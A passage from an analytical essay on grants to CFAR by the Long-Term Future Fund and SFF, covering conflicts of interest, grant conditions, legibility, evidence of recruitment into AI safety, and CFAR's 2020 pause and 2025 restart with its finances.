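Habryka opposed having managers withdraw often from decisions about applicants they had ties to. The managers worked part-time, and often only one or two of them knew enough about an applicant to judge it. Those managers were also the most likely to have ties to it. He argued that if they withdrew, the fund would miss some of its best opportunities, and applicants would suffer for having worked with a manager. He preferred to disclose the ties and let donors judge. One critic replied that a manager who withdraws can still share what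 they know with the others, who would then have to investigate the grant more carefully themselves.

Both arguments apply to CFAR. Many of Habryka's doubts came from conversations with its staff that a stranger might never have had. But he could have shared those doubts with another manager and left the decision to them.

He had ties to more of the recipients in SFF's 2021-H1 round. While he was a recommender, CFAR received its $1,207,000 and LessWrong received $1,055,000 through CFAR. The LTFF, where he was still a manager, received $675,000 from Tallinn. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) also reports that payment. The three payments made up about 30% of the money on the list.

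Habryka may not have directed any of this money, since there were six recommenders and SFF does not publish who backed which applicant. Its announcement does not describe a rule for conflicts of interest, but the procedure for the later $9.6 million round, in which Habryka also served, is public. Recommenders declared their conflicts after reading the list of applicants, and the group voted on each conflict at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion and could not give the applicant any money.

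If the same rule applied in the earlier round, Habryka could not have funded LessWrong himself. The rule affects the final amounts less than one might expect, because an applicant needs only one keen supporter and the other recommenders can make up the difference.

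## The disputed points and the evidence on each

Habryka posted the April 2019 grants on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and the post drew more than 240 comments. Few of them were about CFAR, although its grant was the largest.

Readers argued most about $28,000 for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction about clear thinking, to give to about 650 students at mathematics olympiads. A commenter called Morgan saw no evidence that this was a good way to spend the money. Each set of books cost up to $43, and Morgan thought a free online talk by the philosopher Peter Singer might do more. Habryka replied that funders should back whatever they think will work best, even if they cannot easily convey their evidence to others, and he took much the same view of CFAR.

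Other readers worried that applicants needed to know the right people. Habryka admitted that the managers had turned down some promising plans because they could not quickly assess the applicant. About six of the 14 grants he wrote up went to recipients he had never dealt with directly, but for most applications somebody on the team at least knew someone who knew the applicant. He estimated that vetting everyone anonymously would have taken another 250 to 500 hours.

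The fund's managers knew CFAR well, and so did other funders. One commenter thought the fund's purpose was to find projects that individual donors and large grantmakers would miss. By that commenter's count, 20 of the 23 recommended grants did this. The exceptions were CFAR, MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit working on AI safety.

### Whether to attach conditions

Milan Griffes, another commenter, quoted two of Habryka's own doubts about CFAR and asked why he had still recommended a large, unrestricted grant. He also asked whether a smaller grant might push CFAR to cover its own costs. Griffes wanted CFAR to have a "survival mode" to fall back on, in which workshop fees would pay for the core staff and basic operations, so that one bad fundraising season could not threaten the organisation. He did not want CFAR to rely entirely on those fees.

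A CFAR donor disagreed. The donor hoped CFAR would improve the reasoning of people who might influence existential risks, including mainstream AI researchers with no interest in effective altruism. Free places seemed important for attracting the most influential of them, and CFAR could offer fewer if it had to rely on fees.

Habryka objected to conditions for a different reason. He thought funders should rarely impose them without knowing in detail how an organisation works, because a change that looks easy from outside may be hard for good reasons. A condition also gives the organisation an incentive to do the minimum required and to be less open with the funder. He preferred to give unrestricted money, suggest changes, and explain what would make him change his mind about CFAR.

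This is close to a condition, because if CFAR knows what would lose it the next grant, it has some incentive to appear successful. Open Philanthropy's 2016 milestones were a more formal version. CFAR had set them itself, which reduced the risk of an outsider demanding something foolish. The milestones seem to have worked better for accounts and management, where both sides could tell whether CFAR had kept its promises, than for measuring career changes.

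The survival mode would have been hard to achieve at CFAR's size. CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop from 2012 to 2020, and it expected to spend $115,000 a month in 2020. With no other income, it would have needed about 30 participants paying full price every month to cover that spending.

But the fees also depended on CFAR's reputation among the people who donated to it. CFAR later wrote that a significant part of its workshop revenue had come from effective altruists who had heard that the workshops would make them better at doing good. They objected less to the price because they saw it as a cost of doing good. If CFAR had lost its reputation among effective altruists, fees and donations might have fallen together, just when it needed the fees to make up for lost donations.

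### Whether outsiders can judge CFAR

Habryka had planned to learn more about CFAR before the fund's next round. In the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) report on that round, published in August, he recommended another $150,000 but wrote that he was still fairly confused about CFAR's long-term plans. Before the Centre for Effective Altruism had finished its checks, a private donor offered to pay the $150,000, so the fund withdrew its recommendation.

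He attributed much of his confusion to CFAR's low legibility, meaning that outsiders could not easily understand and check its work. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who wrote about governments that reorganise the world to make it easier to monitor. For example, spruces planted in a grid are easier to tax than a wild forest, though they may be less productive.

Habryka compared CFAR with AMF, a charity that distributes anti-malaria bed nets in poor countries. A donor can predict what AMF will do next year and check whether the nets arrived. If AMF spent a tenth of its money paying religious leaders to preach good morals, Habryka would feel it had broken an agreement, even if the preaching did some good.

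Habryka then imagined an "AMF 2.0" whose staff could spend the money on whatever they thought best, such as deworming pills, speculative medical research or political campaigns. A donor could learn little about this charity from trials of bed nets, and would have to judge how well the staff think and how good the internal culture is. He thought CFAR was this kind of charity.

He saw real advantages in CFAR not chasing a single number, because this avoided some of the problems that simple measures of success create. When an organisation pursues such a measure, people learn to game it. Job applicants learn to imitate the signs of a good candidate, and the organisation may give funders only flattering information. It may also have to keep a promise it made to look predictable, even after finding something better to do.

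Still, Habryka thought CFAR had gone too far. A legible organisation collects evidence that holds up from several points of view, so it can be more confident that its work is having an effect. Habryka's argument is a good reason not to judge CFAR by one crude number, such as how many people it teaches. It is a weaker reason for having little evidence at all, because CFAR could have published several imperfect measures without targeting any of them.

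In the absence of such evidence, he relied on his trust in CFAR's decisions, for which he gave four reasons:

- He expected Anna Salamon to make much of CFAR's future strategy, and thought she had made good decisions before.
- CFAR's culture rested on the philosophy of science and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to shape the rationality community.
- He had made many of his own best strategic decisions at CFAR events or with their help.
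- Several promising people were about to finish its instructor training.

He conceded that this would probably not persuade others. It also reversed part of his April assessment, in which he had worried that Salamon had stepped back from strategy and that CFAR could not attract good people. He had talked to CFAR since then, so he may have had good reasons for the change, but donors to the fund could not check them.

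Habryka was stricter about another applicant in the same round. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, had published about 60 testimonials from clients. He gave them little weight because none contained any criticism, and he reasoned that an unbiased sample would have included some disappointed clients. The same caution applies to his own experience of CFAR, because people who gained a lot from its events were more likely to stay in the community and become grantmakers than people who gained little. His good experience shows that CFAR could help a person think strategically, but not how often it did.

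### Whether CFAR caused people to enter AI safety

In the application that the Long-Term Future Fund quoted in August 2019, CFAR called recruitment its most legible form of impact and probably its most important. In 2016, by contrast, Salamon had put better collective reasoning ahead of adding more people. Habryka also valued another benefit more than recruitment.

CFAR gave two kinds of evidence. It said that 27% of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended a CFAR workshop. It also counted 24 graduates of its programmes who had later decided to work on AI safety:

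| Employer | Graduates |
|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 |
| OpenAI's safety team | 3 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley | 2 |
| Ought | 1 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1 |
| DeepMind's safety team | 1 |

The conference figure shows that CFAR reached a large part of a small field, but not that it brought those people in. If a quarter of the people already working on AI safety had gone to a workshop to learn something or meet colleagues, about a quarter of the conference would have been CFAR alumni even if the workshops had never changed anyone's career. CFAR itself claimed a causal role for only some of the alumni there.

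The list of 24 is better evidence because these people chose AI safety after taking part in a programme. But CFAR often looked for participants who were likely to make that choice anyway. Timelines Wiki records a 2015 recommendation of $111,757 for a CFAR workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". Some students in such a group would probably have gone into AI safety without a workshop.

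The 16 people at MIRI raise a further difficulty, since MIRI used joint programmes with CFAR to find staff. The workshop mattered far more for people MIRI would never otherwise have met than for those who would have applied directly, for whom it was just a stage in the hiring process.

CFAR estimated its own counterfactual impact on each person's decision, but put the estimates in a confidential part of the application, so outsiders can only try different assumptions. In the table below, the credit is the average probability that a graduate would not have entered the field without CFAR.

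| Credit to CFAR | Expected number of people added | At MIRI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 8 | 4 |

So the same list is consistent with two extra people or a dozen. Because two thirds of the people in every row are at MIRI, the value of the total also depends heavily on what a funder thinks of MIRI's research.

A funder might also count the same recruit twice. In the same August report, Habryka wrote that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was very likely the most important way of recruiting productive researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Somebody might read the book at 17, attend a workshop at 21 and join MIRI at 23. If they would not have joined without both the book and the workshop, each can be credited with one recruit, but a funder who adds the two effects will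 count two recruits instead of one.

CFAR may also have left people out. Its application said it was listing "some graduates", and the list doesn't cover any benefit to people already in the field or anyone who found work on AI safety after 2019. But the 24 people listed are a small share of everyone CFAR taught. CFAR later put total attendance at its longer programmes at about 1,900, which counts people each time they attended and includes some later programmes. The 24 are a little over 1% of that figure.

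A stronger test would compare applicants who attended with similar applicants who did not, counting how many in each group were working on AI safety several years later. Assigning applicants at random would be best, though a funder might dislike turning away good candidates for an experiment. CFAR has acknowledged that most of its material has not been tested in randomised trials.

Even an accurate count of recruits would not show whether they made AI safer. CFAR counted jobs on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as successes, but both companies also build advanced AI. By December 2025 Salamon was worried about the rationality community's "tendency to enable AI companies", though she did not say this applied to anyone on CFAR's list. A funder who shares her worry would want to know what the recruits worked on before counting them as a benefit.

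### Whether the source of past impact still worked

Griffes suggested that the disagreement about the April grant might stem from different views on whether what had made CFAR effective was already broken. Habryka agreed with that explanation, but he expected CFAR to keep producing the same kind of value.

About a year later CFAR largely stopped operating. CFAR (2025) describes itself as active from 2012 to 2020 and then "pretty quiet until mid-2025". It ran about sixty retreats of four days or more in the first period. During the quiet years it still ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, kept a house for events in Bodega Bay, California, and supported a few projects related to rationality.

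The timing is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because the COVID-19 pandemic would have interrupted residential workshops in 2020 however well they worked. Salamon's own account is better evidence. She wrote in CFAR's announcement of new workshops that she had "something of an existential crisis" in 2020. She had come to think that her work at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI relied too much on getting many people to adopt the same view.

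In CFAR's later fundraising post, Salamon criticized the old workshops in more detail. She wrote that she had been constantly frightened about AI risk. She had judged participants largely by whether they might do good work on AI safety, give money or help spread the community's culture, and had given less attention to people with other interesting skills. She thought CFAR had claimed more authority than it deserved, and that participants who got used to deferring to its instructors might later defer to somebody dangerous. The staff suffered too, and many sacrificed a great deal for CFAR, for example by working more than 60 hours a week.

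If Salamon is right, recruiting people for AI safety interfered with teaching them to think for themselves. That would be a more serious problem than the loss of the original staff, which worried Habryka in 2019. Salamon was one of those staff, and her criticism covers the years when they were in charge.

Her account is one person's view of her own past, written after she had changed her mind. She still credits the old CFAR with a large part in creating the Bay Area rationality community and the AI-safety movement. She also wrote that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had mostly taken over CFAR's work of spreading useful concepts and introducing newcomers to the community, and had done it spectacularly well. A funder that mainly wanted those benefits could have moved its money to Lightcone.

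Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time, commented on the announcement of the new workshops that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had pursued aims they often did not disclose. He estimated that this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants. Sabien named nobody and gave no examples, and another commenter replied that specific observations would let readers judge the charge and CFAR answer it. Sabien had also been out of contact with CFAR since 2019. But his complaint partly matches Salamon's admission that the staff had tried to do something "to" their guests.

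SFF's support for CFAR peaked after the regular workshops had stopped. Its recommendations from the second half of 2020 to the end of 2022 totaled $1,911,000, about 86% of everything it recommended for CFAR's own work. This was general support, which CFAR could spend on its venue, its remaining staff or the workshops in the Czech Republic. The size of these awards is therefore not evidence that the regular workshops were still recruiting people.

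CFAR started again with a pilot workshop in California in November 2025. It kept the old format of about 25 participants for four and a half days, and about two thirds of the content came from the old classes. All the instructors were now part-time. Fees ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. Salamon was relieved by the results and felt relaxed around the participants. One instructor said it was the first time they had liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them.

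The new CFAR no longer tries to recruit people for AI-safety work, and it no longer asks for money on the grounds that its workshops would reduce AI risk. Even if the new workshops go very well, they will not settle the argument between Griffes and Habryka, which was about workshops with a different purpose.

They do test whether CFAR can live on fees, and so far it cannot. The November workshop lost about $28,400. In December 2025 CFAR had $129,000, enough for about four months, and expected the following net costs in 2026:

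| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue, after income from rentals and savings on its own events | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Four workshops | about $130,600 |
| Developing the curriculum | about $25,000 |

CFAR wanted at least $125,000 from its fundraiser and hoped for $200,000. If it raised nothing, it could sell the Bodega Bay house and run on the proceeds for a few years. Salamon said she would rather close CFAR than go back to its old way of raising money.

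The fundraiser fell short. On Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, CFAR reported that it had held a workshop in January 2026 and planned the next for September, a slower pace than the four a year it had budgeted for. It also reported receiving $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025 and $166,000 from a private donor in the third. SFF's public list shows no award for CFAR's own work that year, so the $150,000 may belong to an earlier award or one missing from the list.
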